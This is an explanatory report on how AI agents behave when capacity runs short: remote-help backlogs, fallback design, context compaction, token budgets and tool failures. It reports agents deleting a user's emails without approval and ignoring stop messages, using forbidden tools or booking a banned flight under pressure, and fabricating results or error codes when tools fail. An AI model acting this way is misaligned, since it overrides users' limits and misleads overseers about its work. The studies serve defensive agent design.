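When many machines ask for human help at once, replies can be delayed, as happened with Waymo's driverless taxis. On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that they can go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog and delayed the replies.

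Waymo (2026) told California's regulator that the first lights failed around noon and that its cars had no notable problems for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above their usual level, and some cars stood at intersections waiting for a reply. Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and met the regulator's definition of needing outside help. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic jams.

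SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this must be the number of stops, since only 829 cars were there. It also says that people had to retrieve cars at least 63 times and that Waymo vehicles delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes.

Waymo has not published how many requests there were or how many assistants were working that evening. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states that in February about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that none of the seven companies that answered a US senator's questions disclosed how often remote assistants step in. Outsiders therefore can't calculate how much reserve capacity the companies have.

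Such a team can fall behind suddenly, as a rough example shows. Suppose 70 assistants each take 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 140 a minute. If 800 cars each ask a question every eight minutes, 100 requests arrive each minute and hardly any car waits. If each car instead has a new question four minutes after its last answer, the team can't keep up, and the average car waits about 1.7 minutes for each reply, blocking other traffic if it is at an intersection.

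The city's emergency staff also had to wait. They called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

Waymo can now mark an area as having a blackout. A company manager quoted in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) said that cars there don't need to ask staff about dark traffic lights. The Voice of San Francisco reported that a city supervisor wanted Waymo to have far more staff available in emergencies. Removing unnecessary questions is the better first step because extra staff take time to arrive. But it is only safe if the cars handle dark lights well without help, and some questions will always remain.

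The order of replies matters too. Stanford CIS published a comment pointing out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so an assistant may have to free a particular car first. Waymo has since introduced a system for prioritising problems. A company whose agents ask employees for approval needs a similar system, especially if the fallback model asks more often than the usual one.

### The case against fallback

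Sometimes it is best to use no replacement and wait for the service to return. The median length of the fifteen outages was 87 minutes, and a report due the next morning can wait that long.

Amazon's engineers almost never use fallback, even for important services. AWS's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* distinguishes fallback, which handles a request by a different method, from failover, which sends the same request to another copy of the same system. The fallback method is usually worse, since otherwise the company would use it all the time. It also runs so rarely that a fault in it can go unnoticed for years, and when it does run, it may put unexpected load on a system that is already in trouble.

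The article's main example is an outage of Amazon's shop in about 2001. The website had started to show shipping speeds for every product. The database that held them was too slow for so many requests, so each web server had a cache. If the cache failed, the server fell back to querying the database directly. This worked for months, until all the caches failed at around the same time. Every web server then queried the database, and it locked up. The whole website went down, and Amazon's warehouses stopped working worldwide because they used the same database. Without the fallback, customers would only have been unable to see shipping speeds.

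The engineers could have found the flaw by reasoning alone. The shop needed the cache only if the database couldn't handle all the requests, and in that case the fallback was dangerous. The same logic applies to a company that plans to move all its agents to a small model on its own server. If that server can carry only a tenth of the load, the switch will overload it and disrupt whatever else runs there.

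Instead of adding a fallback, Amazon prefers to make the main system more reliable and to send data before it's needed. For example, its cloud servers receive login credentials that stay valid for many hours, so the servers keep working if the system that issues the credentials fails. A customer of OpenAI or Anthropic can similarly prepare answers in advance, but can't make the provider's service more reliable. Amazon's argument is therefore strong against an untested fallback but weaker against having a second provider.

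The article recommends that companies run a fallback continuously if they need one. A company could send 10% of its tasks to the second provider every day. Errors in the prompts or tool formats then show up while the main model is still available, and the company can compare the quality of the two models. It should assign whole tasks so that agents don't change models halfway through. The drawback is that the company has to maintain everything for two models, although some of this work is unavoidable. Casey and colleagues report that providers retire models about once a year, and Verint has to test replacements each time.

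Handling 10% of the work each day doesn't show whether the fallback can handle all of it, so a company also needs a drill. Ticong suggests temporarily removing the main model and checking that employees can finish the same task without asking for new access, rebuilding their prompts or waiting for engineers. Khraishi and colleagues recommend replaying old conversations through the backup model beforehand, which would reveal many bad pairings without affecting users. If the plan relies on people, they should take part in the drill, which also gives them practice.

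During a drill, however, the second provider is working normally and other customers are still using their usual services, so a company can't rehearse what happens when they all switch at once. Capacity reserved by contract helps in that case. If the second provider is down too, as it could have been on 3 September, the company has to rely on stored answers, rules, its own staff or a model on its own hardware.

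## What is lost when an agent's context window fills up?

An agent can also run out of room while every provider is working normally. Its history of user messages, model replies and tool results grows with every step until it no longer fits into the context window. The four models tested in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) have context windows of 400,000 to about a million tokens. Even these can fill up, because a single run on some long-task benchmarks produces several hundred thousand tokens on average.

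### Five ways to make room

When the window fills up, the program that assembles the model's prompts and runs its tools can stop the task and show the user an error, so nothing disappears unnoticed. A program that relies on the advertised window may reach this point early. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's service rejected GPT-5.4-mini prompts of about 300,000 tokens as too long, although the documentation gives a window of 400,000. The researchers suspect that hidden instructions take up some of the window, but space reserved for the answer would also explain the rejections.

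Truncation drops the oldest messages. It is fast and needs no model call, but the oldest message often contains the task and the user's rules. Some programs drop messages from the middle instead.

A program can also trim tool results, which make up much of an agent's history. In Salle and colleagues' tests, the coding agent OpenCode kept the latest 40,000 tokens of tool output and replaced older output with a short note saying it had been cleared. The agent could still see which files it had read and reopen them. Reopening works less well for a web page that has since changed.

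Compaction replaces the history with a summary, which a model usually writes. The program can also move material to files, such as notes or a copy of the whole conversation, which the agent can read when it needs to.

Many agents combine these methods. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code shortens large tool outputs before it resorts to summarizing, while OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI only summarize.

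### One compaction, step by step

The program starts a compaction when the history reaches a set share of the context window:

history length ≥ α × context window

With a 200,000-token window and α at 0.9, this happens at 180,000 tokens. According to Salle and colleagues, most coding agents set α between 0.9 and 0.95.

Tirmazi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks Codex to fix an error in a file called main.py. The agent reads the file, finds the fault on line 42, changes the line and runs the project's tests. The long test output pushes the history past the threshold, so Codex sends the model the entire history with a fixed instruction to summarize it. The summary then replaces the history, and the agent continues from there.

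The agent's next step depends on a few sentences of that summary. It may treat the task as finished if they mention the change to line 42 but not the failed tests, or look for the same fault again if they mention the failed tests but not the change.

In Wang and colleagues' tests, the open models summarized histories of 100,000 tokens in between 350 and 860 tokens on average. The summaries were hardly longer for longer histories. One model wrote 672 tokens about a history of 10,000 tokens and 857 about one of 100,000, so a longer history loses a larger share of its detail.

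Compaction also frees memory on the server. In the earlier Llama example, replacing a history of 100,000 tokens with a summary of 1,000 tokens reduces the KV cache from 13.1 GB to 0.13 GB. An operator short of GPU memory therefore has a reason to make agents compact early, even if their windows are half empty.

The full history usually stays on disk, but it is no longer in the model's context, and the next compaction summarizes the previous summary and whatever has happened since. Writing a fresh summary from the full record for every question would avoid summarizing summaries, but it is slow and expensive. Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that Claude Fable 5 would need about 26 minutes and $13 to summarize an 800,000-token record in 100,000 tokens.

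### What a summary cannot hold

Tirmazi and colleagues also prove limits on what compaction can achieve. They treat the history as a collection of items, each with a size, and give the compacted text a budget of B bits. Selection, such as truncation, keeps some items unchanged, with a total size of at most B. Generation, such as summarization, can write any text that fits into B. Somebody then asks a question, and the model has to answer it from the compacted text alone.

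Their main theorem shows that the smallest budget that keeps the error rate at or below a chosen level equals what computer scientists call one-way communication complexity. In that setting, one person knows the history and another knows only the question. The first may send the second a single message, and the second must then answer. The shortest message that works is as long as the shortest sufficient summary, because the two problems are the same. Known results about such messages therefore also apply to compaction.

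A further theorem shows that generation can need less space than selection. Suppose an agent must remember exactly which of 1,024 possible items occurred, and each item has a 10-bit name. Generated text can use one bit per item to record yes or no, which takes 1,024 bits. Selection can only keep the names of the items that occurred, which takes up to 10,240 bits. For n items, generation needs n bits and selection needs up to n × log₂ n bits.

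The limits matter most when the agent can't predict what it will be asked. If it has listed a project's software packages, and the user may later ask about any package in existence, the compacted text has to identify the entire list, however it is worded.

The theorems cover a single compaction and assume that whoever asks the question hasn't seen the summary. They measure information in bits and don't establish whether a language model could write or read such an efficient code. If one summary is too short to hold an answer, further compactions can't recover it, so the lower limits also apply to long sessions. These limits don't apply to an agent that can reopen its files, because it doesn't have to answer from the compacted text alone.

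To see how a real service compares, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 a list of 15,000 web addresses, about 500,000 tokens long. They had Anthropic's compaction service summarize the list, with an instruction saying that all later questions would ask whether an address was on it. Using the summary, Opus was wrong 51–56% of the time in three runs of 200 questions, no better than guessing. With the full list in its context, it was wrong 2% of the time.

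The summaries were only about 1,800 characters each. At that length, even the best possible code would produce about 26% errors, and a Bloom filter, a standard compact way to store a set, would produce about 32%. Opus could choose any representation but mostly described the kinds of website on the list. By the same formula, a 15-kilobyte Bloom filter would reduce errors to 1%, but a language model may not be able to decode one. It is more practical for an agent to save the list in a file and search it.

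### The deleted inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, asked an AI agent running on the open-source assistant OpenClaw to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete. She told it not to act without her approval, but it began deleting emails. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer hosting it.

In posts reproduced by Willison (2026), Yue wrote that the same request had worked well on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent lost her instruction. The screenshot of the chat shows that she then sent three messages between 6:01 and 6:03 p.m. telling the agent to stop. Yue's explanation would account for why the deletions started, but not for why the agent carried on after those messages.

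Wang and colleagues staged a similar situation with an agent based on the open model gpt-oss-120b. The agent had tools to list, read and delete emails, but the user had asked only for suggestions. When the history passed 100,000 tokens, the model summarized it using the same instruction that OpenClaw uses. The user then sent a message such as "continue", which did not authorize any deletion. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email before the summary, but in 30 of them it deleted emails without approval afterwards.

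The summary kept the rule in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of these 25 (8%) and in 28 of the other 75 (37%). The sessions combined 20 random seeds with five ways of saying "continue", so they are not fully independent, but the difference is large.

In another version, the user repeated the rule in the first message after compaction. The agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. In one session the paper describes, the summary had changed the task from suggesting deletions to carrying them out, which may be why repeating the rule was not always enough.

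### How often rules disappear

Wang and colleagues define a side constraint as a rule that limits how an agent may carry out a task and stays in force until the user changes it, such as "draft emails but never send them." To measure how many of these rules survive, they built a test suite called CONPACT, which places each of 15 rules in 50 long histories from each of three settings: chat, tool use and web research. In most tests, the history was about 100,000 tokens long and the rule was at the beginning.

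On average, only 17% of the rules survived compaction, but the results varied widely. In tests on longer histories, GPT-5.4-mini kept 98% of the rules in web research and 7% in chat, both times using OpenClaw's instruction to list the user's constraints under a separate heading. The chat histories were especially hard because each joined about 128 separate conversations, so a summarizer could reasonably treat a rule from the first one as out of date. However, the researchers also tested 126 rules that people had written in real requests to fix software, and no method kept more than 29% of them.

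Salle and colleagues found much less loss in 44 sessions in which people worked with Claude Code. Of 269 constraints, 81% survived the next compaction. Part of the difference comes from how the study defined a constraint, and better models may also contribute. More than a third of the 269 described what the agent should build, such as a new button, and only 6% of those disappeared. Of the instructions about how to work, 36% disappeared, as did 37% of those about what to leave alone, such as a certain folder.

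The losses add up over a long task. Salle and colleagues also had agents rebuild existing programs under three rules: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original program. The first summary left out about one of the three rules on average, the tenth about two, and the thirtieth nearly all of them. Once a summary has omitted a rule, later summaries can't restore it. Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.5 rules per summary, while GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.7, even though the instruction explicitly asked for constraints. Some agents cheated, but they began before the first compaction, so the missing rules can't have caused it.

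*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) provides better evidence that losing rules changes behaviour. Chen gave seven models a rule, then some other work, and finally a request that broke the rule. The models never complied with the request when they had the full history, but they complied 30% of the time after one compaction. They complied 47% of the time when they had never received the rule, so compaction removed almost two-thirds of the rule's effect. In tests that included hostile text, models broke the rule in 38% of cases when the summary omitted it, and never when the summary kept it.

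Violations of company rules, such as a $100 spending limit or a ban on emailing outsiders, rose the most, from 0% to 50%. Violations of general safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number, rose by only 6 percentage points, because training has taught the models to refuse such requests anyway. A safety test that covers only these norms would miss most of the increase in violations.

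Chen also had one model write the summary and another act on it. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 7% of cases when it used its own summary and in 53% when it used one written by DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A developer who has a cheaper model write the summaries should therefore test how well that model preserves rules, even if the main model is reliable.

Chen deliberately kept the summaries short, which made the average result worse than it needed to be. When the limit rose from 15 words to 300, the share of summaries that preserved the rule rose from 23% to 88%, and violations fell from 28% to 7%. This improvement takes only a few hundred more tokens. Chen's tests of other methods suggest another easy improvement, which is to keep the oldest and latest messages and drop the middle. This led to no violations, compared with 26% of cases for a summary and 38% for keeping only the latest messages, but it protects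 only rules that the user gives at the start.

### Why the work itself often survives

An agent can forget its rules and still do well on the task. Salle and colleagues varied the threshold for starting compaction between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. GPT-5.4 compacted about 15 times per run at the lowest threshold and twice at the highest, but its scores hardly changed. Claude Opus 4.6's scores were similarly stable. The older GPT-5.3-Codex was more sensitive, and its score on a benchmark that asks agents to reproduce research papers fell from about 0.60 to 0.38 at the lowest threshold.

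Salle and colleagues attribute this resilience to agents' ability to look information up again. The code and notes an agent has written are still on disk, but a rule that the user typed into the chat usually exists nowhere else. A benchmark that scores only the finished program will therefore not show that the rules have been lost.

The reasons behind earlier decisions can also be hard to recover. When the program deleted most of the model's older reasoning before each summary, GPT-5.4's score on the research papers fell from 0.59 to 0.43, while Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex were unaffected. A caching fault caused a similar loss in Claude Code in spring 2026. Summaries by the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 lowered GPT-5.4's score by the same amount but made no clear difference to Opus. These comparisons are rough, with only two runs for each of three papers, but they suggest developers should test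 a compaction method separately for each model.

### Why deleting single words breaks agents

Some methods shorten a text by deleting individual tokens, usually those that are easiest to predict from their surroundings. Readers can often still understand the result, and these methods work well for answering questions about documents. But when *AGORA* (Zhang and Sun, 2026) tested two of them on agents, they made the agents almost useless.

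An agent in a simulated web shop must write commands in an exact form, such as search[men's shoes size 10]. The brackets and the word "size" are easy to predict, so the compressor deletes them and leaves something like "search men's shoes 10", which the shop doesn't accept. The agent presumably copies the damaged form from its own history.

Zhang and Sun tried 17 combinations of model, method and task in the web shop and a text-based household game, and the average reward fell to 0.05 or less, on a scale from 0 to 1, in all of them. Retraining one of the compressors didn't help. But in a third environment, a game of science experiments, one method retained 49–69% of the baseline reward.

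Their own system, AGORA, keeps or drops whole steps, each consisting of an action and its result. It always keeps the standing instructions, the task, the current situation and the last two steps. A small model estimates which of the other steps would change the agent's next action if they were missing, and AGORA keeps as many of those as fit. Agents retained about 92% of their original reward on average. In the household game, however, this was partly because AGORA shortened prompts by a factor of only 1.0 to 1.7.

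Much of the benefit came from simply keeping the fixed parts and the last two steps, which retained about 84% of the reward without the small model. With 30 tasks per combination, the difference between 84% and 92% is uncertain. Both methods preserve a rule in the first message, but a rule the user adds halfway through is part of an ordinary step and can disappear with it.

### What each remedy protects

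| Remedy | Cost in tokens | What it cannot protect |
|---|---|---|
| Pinning rules outside the summary | About 47 per call for a short policy | Rules that nobody identified as rules |
| Permissions enforced outside the model | None, apart from messages about blocked actions | Rules that software can't check, such as a preferred style |
| Files the agent can read again | The length of the text it reads | Anything the agent doesn't know it has forgotten |
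| Earlier compaction | More summaries, but shorter prompts in between | Rules that must survive many rounds |
| A pause for the user to confirm | Few or none, but it takes the user's time | Omissions the user overlooks, and work done overnight |

With **pinning**, the program stores rules separately and inserts them word for word after every compaction. In Chen's main tests, this reduced violations from 30% to zero. Agents still completed 99% of permitted actions, so they did not become overcautious. A 47-token policy adds about 1,800 tokens over a 39-call task, and the server can read most of them from its cache. In some of Chen's tests, however, a forged operator message could still override pinned rules.

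A company can write down its policies in advance, but users state many rules in passing, so the system also has to recognize them. Wang and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, read each user message and copy any lasting rule to a separate list, which the program adds to the end of every summary. The list contained 90–95% of the rules in the three CONPACT settings. Telling the summarizer to preserve every rule instead raised the share of rules kept in chat from 1–3% to 25–38%. Extraction took at most 13 seconds for a history of 100,000 tokens.

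It was least reliable for rules about actions, such as not sending emails. It missed 12% of these, and losing them can do the most damage. The published design also explains how to add rules to the list but not how to remove them. So if Yue had approved the deletions, her instruction to wait would still have been on the list, and the agent might have refused to continue.

**Permissions** work even if the agent has forgotten everything. An email agent can have an account that allows it to read and label messages but not delete them, or the mail program can require the user to approve each batch of deletions. With either restriction, losing Yue's instruction would have led at most to a request she could decline. Permissions are the better protection for actions that are hard to undo, because repeating the rule still failed in 13% of sessions in Wang and colleagues' experiment. But somebody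 has to set the permissions in advance, and software can't enforce a rule such as "ask me if you're unsure about the design".

Files preserve far more than a summary can. For example, Codex reads standing rules from a file called AGENTS.md, and the blog post *Governance Decay and Self-Compacting Agents* reports that Codex reloads this file every turn. The rules therefore survive compaction, but a 2,000-token file adds far more tokens to every call than a short pinned policy does.

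Material that an agent reads only when needed takes up less context but is easier to miss. The agent can search for a list it remembers exists, but it has no reason to look for a rule it has forgotten. Salle and colleagues saved a copy of the full history before each compaction and noted its location in the summary. This did not improve any model's score, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score on the research papers fell from 0.38 to about 0.24.

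**Earlier compaction** gives the summarizer less text. The same blog post recommends starting at about 60% of the window. Wang and colleagues' results support this for a single compaction. With OpenClaw's instruction, gpt-oss-120b kept 59% of the rules at the start of a 50,000-token tool-use history and 36% when the history was 100,000 tokens. But an agent that compacts at half the length has to do it about twice as often. If a rule has a 59% chance of surviving each compaction, its chance of surviving two is 0.59 × 0.59, or 35%, about the same as for one compaction at 100,000 tokens. A rule that has already made it into one summary may be more likely to survive the next, but early compaction still doesn't replace pinning.

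**A pause for confirmation** would let the user correct the summary before the agent acts on it. None of these studies tested this. It would use few tokens, since the summary already exists, but the user would have to notice omissions in a text that may look complete. Users would also give frequent requests less attention, and GPT-5.3-Codex compacted an average of 28 times per run at the lowest threshold in Salle and colleagues' tests. A program could instead show only the list of rules and ask the user to confirm it before the first irreversible action after a compaction. If nobody answers, the agent can continue with work that is safe to reverse.

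## How should an agent stop when it cannot finish?

Compaction can free room in a context window, but it can't refill a token budget or lift a rate limit. An agent that exhausts its budget or reaches its rate limit has to stop with its work unfinished. To stop well, it must anticipate this while it still has enough tokens and requests left to put the work in order.

### Do agents know what they have left?

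Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested in *BAGEN* how well agents can predict the resources they still need to finish a task. They let an agent work without a limit and recorded the run. They then showed the same model the record up to each step, with the amount used so far, and asked it either to estimate a range for what it still needed or to declare the task impossible. The tasks were a box-pushing puzzle, questions that take several searches, software bugs to fix, and a simulated warehouse with limits on money, time and space.

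The five models were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 Instant and Qwen3-235B. In successful runs on the software bugs, the true cost fell within the predicted range only 6.5% of the time for Qwen and 44.3% for GPT-5.2. The highest rate for any model on any task was 50.2%. On every task, all five models underestimated the cost more often than they overestimated it. How well a model did the work was a poor guide to how well it estimated the cost. Opus fixed the most bugs (71.9%), but its ranges contained the true cost less often than those of GPT-5.2, which fixed 57.8%.

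The models were also slow to predict failure. In runs that later failed, they still rated the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Their answers changed sharply only in the last fifth.

Acting on these late warnings is still worthwhile when capacity is short. When Lin and colleagues ended each run the first time the model called the task impossible, they saved 28–64% of the tokens in failed runs and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Suppose 100 tasks use the same number of tokens each and 60 succeed. Saving half the tokens on the 40 failures frees enough for 20 more tasks, about 12 of which would succeed, while stopping early loses about 4 successes at most. Stopping early works best for long tasks and saved almost nothing on the short search tasks.

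Training can improve the estimates somewhat. After training, a small model's accuracy in judging whether a puzzle was still solvable rose from 25.5% to about 90%. But after further training, fewer than half of the ranges it predicted contained the actual resource use, and models trained on one kind of task did much worse on another.

Showing an agent how many tokens it has left does not solve the problem either. *Agent in a Bottle* (Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues, 2026) gave agents ten hours and 5 million tokens to process between 2.6 and 5.6 million items, such as product listings. That is about one or two tokens per item, too few for a model call on each, so the agents had to build something that used fewer tokens, such as a small program. They could check their remaining tokens at any time and knew that the run would end at the limit. Still, 21 of 60 runs hit the token limit, and 8 of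 those had not delivered the results file.

GPT 5.6 Sol accounted for four of the eight. In one run, it noted that it had to monitor the budget, then started a script that called the model for thousands of items in turn. The budget ran out soon after. An agent can't easily monitor its balance while a script is spending it, so the script needs its own cap.

The researchers repeated the 21 runs without enforcing the limit. Opus 5's average score for recognising AI-written text rose from 0.713 to 0.929, where guessing scores 0.5, and GPT 5.6 Sol's score for extracting product details rose from 0.184 to 0.386. Some of these changes may be chance, since each repeat was a fresh attempt. Of all 60 runs, 47 still scored clearly below the same model's score when it reads the items one by one, down from 48. The limit therefore ruined some runs, but most of the weak results had other causes.

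Agents also stop too early. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two long research projects in which the agents left more than half of their API budgets unspent. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. When several problems share one budget, agents tend to overspend on the early ones. In *R³-Bench* (2026), every model tested without tools became less accurate from the first problem to the sixth.

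### Answers that are usable at any moment

In 1988, the computer scientists Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy introduced the term "anytime algorithm" for a method that gives a usable answer whenever it is interrupted and a better answer the longer it runs. A route planner, for example, can start with any route that reaches every customer and keep shortening it until the van has to leave.

Agents can do many tasks this way. A research agent can write a short answer from its first few sources and revise it as it reads more. The agents in Sonthalia and colleagues' test could have used a crude rule to fill in the whole results file within minutes, then replaced those results with better ones. The eight runs that delivered nothing would then have delivered at least the crude results.

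Other tasks produce little of use until late. In *Executable but Unfaithful* (2026), coding agents wrote software tests under time limits. With 60 seconds, on average 10.5% of their Java tests and 5.5% of their Python tests ran successfully. With 600 seconds, more than 91% did in both languages. The agents needed the extra time to run and repair their tests. An overloaded service should delay such a task rather than start it with a tenth of the time it needs.

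Developers can often arrange for an interruption to do no harm, even if the agent's partly finished work is unusable. A coding agent can edit a copy of a program while customers continue to use the old version, and replace the old version only when the new one passes its tests. If the agent runs out of budget before then, the company loses the agent's work, but the old version keeps running.

### An interrupted move of 500 customer records

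Suppose an agent has to move 500 customer records to a new system, one at a time. The system confirms the first 309. The reply for record 310 never arrives, and the system rejects record 311 with error 429 because the company has used up its daily quota.

A careless agent keeps trying. Each attempt sends its whole history to the model again, so if the history is 70,000 tokens long, 20 attempts take 1.4 million tokens. When its budget runs out, the program running it ends the job. The next morning, an employee finds no record of how far it got and restarts the job from the beginning. More than 300 customers now have duplicate records, and some receive two invoices.

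To stop well, an agent needs someone to have prepared for it before the first record is sent. One preparation is a checkpoint, which is saved progress from which the work can resume. The program writes a line to a file before it sends each record and another when the new system confirms it. Record 310 has only the first line, so its status is unknown. The program should write these lines rather than the model, since a model may skip an entry and would use tokens on each one.

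The requests should also be idempotent, meaning safe to repeat. Each one carries an identifier based on the customer's old number, and the new system ignores a second request with the same identifier. The agent can then send customer 310 again without knowing whether the first attempt worked. If the new system doesn't support identifiers, the agent has to look up customer 310 before it tries again.

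Undoing work also takes capacity, often from the service that has run short. The company may want to undo the move so that all its customers are in one place, but deleting the copies would take more than 300 further requests to the new system, which is refusing them. It is safer to keep using the old system until all 500 records have arrived, and then switch. Actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email about the new account, should wait until after the switch.

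The agent also needs a reserve of tokens for closing down. Suppose it takes three model calls to read the checkpoint file, check the totals and write a note. If each call includes a history of 70,000 tokens, the three use about 210,000, so an agent with a budget of 5 million shouldn't start new work after about 4.79 million. A reserve of 10,000 tokens wouldn't cover even one call, unless the budget counts cached tokens at a much lower rate. No reserve helps if the model is unavailable, so the program should be able to produce a basic note from the checkpoint file alone.

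In a good handover note, the agent lists what is done, undone and uncertain: "Customers 1–309 have been copied and confirmed. Customer 310 was sent but there was no reply, and it is safe to send again. Customers 311–500 have not been started. The quota resets at midnight UTC. The old system is still live, and no customer has received an email. Work can restart from the checkpoint file." The agent should also repeat the user's rules word for word, because compaction may have removed them from its history.

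Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SHIELDA*, propose a general framework along these lines that treats handling the failed step, directing the remaining work and recovering an earlier state as separate decisions. Their review of 55 studies found 36 kinds of agent failure, including exceeding a token limit and stopping too early. However, they tried the framework on only one agent.

### What agents do when a tool fails

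A handover note is useful only if the agent admits that it hasn't finished. Researchers test whether agents do this by making their tools fail on purpose, a method called fault injection. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) gave four agents 30 tasks involving files, databases and web requests, and set a tool to fail in 2,100 runs. The table shows how those runs ended for five of the nine faults.

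| Fault | Correct answer | False answer | Admitted failure or gave no result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete data that looks normal | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Network error, such as a 503 | 58.3% | 13.9% | 27.8% |
| Locked database | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |

Timeouts, network errors and locked databases are typical of overload, and in this test each retry had a 50% chance of success. Retrying up to three times would therefore have worked 87.5% of the time, so the agents seem to have given up too soon, although the weaker ones may have failed some tasks anyway. Endless loops were less of a problem. When a fault was permanent, agents repeated the same visibly failing call three or more times in only 8% of runs, and most of those runs ended without a false answer.

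Incomplete data did the most damage because it came without an error message. In one run, an agent received half of a table, added it up and reported revenue of $32,000 when the true figure was $48,750. Some agents overlook even a visible warning. In Sonthalia and colleagues' test, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite read a file, and the output ended with a notice that only lines 1–49 were shown. The model concluded that the job had 49 items rather than millions, delivered 49 answers and declared the task complete with almost 4.95 million tokens left.

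The rate of false answers also depended on the model. DeepSeek-V4 gave them in 5.5% of runs, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 19.0% and Llama-3.1-8B in 25.9%. An instruction never to invent results lowered the average from 17.3% to 13.7%, but it didn't help with incomplete data because the agents had no sign that anything was missing. A second model that monitored the agent lowered the average to 10.8% and raised the share of correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3%. It also helped little with incomplete data, because it ran only after a visible error. Tools that report how many rows they should have returned would address the cause more directly.

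When Kaynar and colleagues stopped the agents from reasoning before they acted, false answers rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, while the share of correct answers stayed the same. If a service cuts reasoning under load, an operator who tracks only correct answers would not notice that more of the failures now look like successes.

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, tested six models and also found that agents rely on error messages. The agents flagged a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error and in 58.8% of trials with a plausible wrong value. They also flagged problems in 26.8% of trials with no introduced fault, so the 58.8% figure overstates their ability to detect wrong values. The reasoning models flagged problems less often than similar models without reasoning, which seems to contradict Kaynar and colleagues. The measure may explain part of the difference, since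 it depended on what the agent said next, and a reasoning model may notice a problem without mentioning it.

A single timeout made no clear difference to the outcome in Kraishan's tests, but lasting faults are much worse. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) modelled faults on public bug reports and found that the average task-completion score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. More than 90% of the runs still finished, so counting finished runs would have hidden most of the damage. The larger of the two models tested coped no better than the smaller one. However, about 91% of these faults were permanent, whereas overload usually passes.

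An agent's instructions can also make it impossible to stop honestly. *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (2026), from researchers at JPMorgan Chase, describes agents that invented error codes when no honest answer satisfied all their rules. This can happen if a company forbids its agent to discuss internal systems or refer customers elsewhere, and then a system fails. The instructions should always allow the agent to say that it couldn't do the task.

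### Does scarcity make agents break rules?

An agent that is running out of time may also skip a required check or use an account without permission. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of behavior with 12 models and 979 scenarios. Each scenario offered two tools for the same task. The permitted tool always returned an error. The other worked, but the instructions forbade its use and explained the harm it would do. The researchers then sent up to 12 messages that increased one of six kinds of pressure, including shortages of time, money and computing resources. Under time pressure, for example, the deadline shrank from more than six months to less than an hour.

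Without pressure, the models used the forbidden tool in 18.6% of scenarios on average. By the end of the messages, they had used it in 46.9%. OpenAI's o3 did so in 10.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 79.0%. When asked directly, the models almost always answered that the tool was not allowed.

The comparison exaggerates the effect of pressure, though. The figure without pressure covers one round of up to 12 turns, while the figure with pressure covers up to 13 such rounds. A model that gave up on the task still received the next message. Some violations may therefore have occurred because models faced a broken tool for longer. But many came immediately after a message, which suggests that pressure also contributed.

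*Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (Jiang and Tang, 2026) found a similar decline. Under high pressure, GPT-4o passed 55% of rule checks, down from 71%, while its task success rate rose from 61% to 69%. In one case, an agent had to get a traveller to Tokyo by 9 a.m. without flying. It found that every train would arrive too late and booked a flight "as an exception". Without the urgent wording, it declined to book one. Asking agents to review their own plans didn't help.

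Both studies mainly used models from 2024 and 2025. The evidence on newer models is mixed and doesn't isolate the effect of scarcity. In *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026), eight models broke safety rules without being asked in 10–30% of cases, with GPT-5.4 at 11.4%. In one test, two models exceeded a limit on investment size more than 90% of the time unprompted, yet no model exceeded it when a user asked. Training a model to refuse bad requests evidently doesn't ensure that it follows the rules while pursuing a goal.

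*Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) reports more encouraging results. Five models, including both GPT-6 models tested, never made a change without valid verification, however hard the user pushed. But this tested pressure from a user rather than a shrinking budget, so it doesn't show how GPT-6 would behave when its budget runs low.

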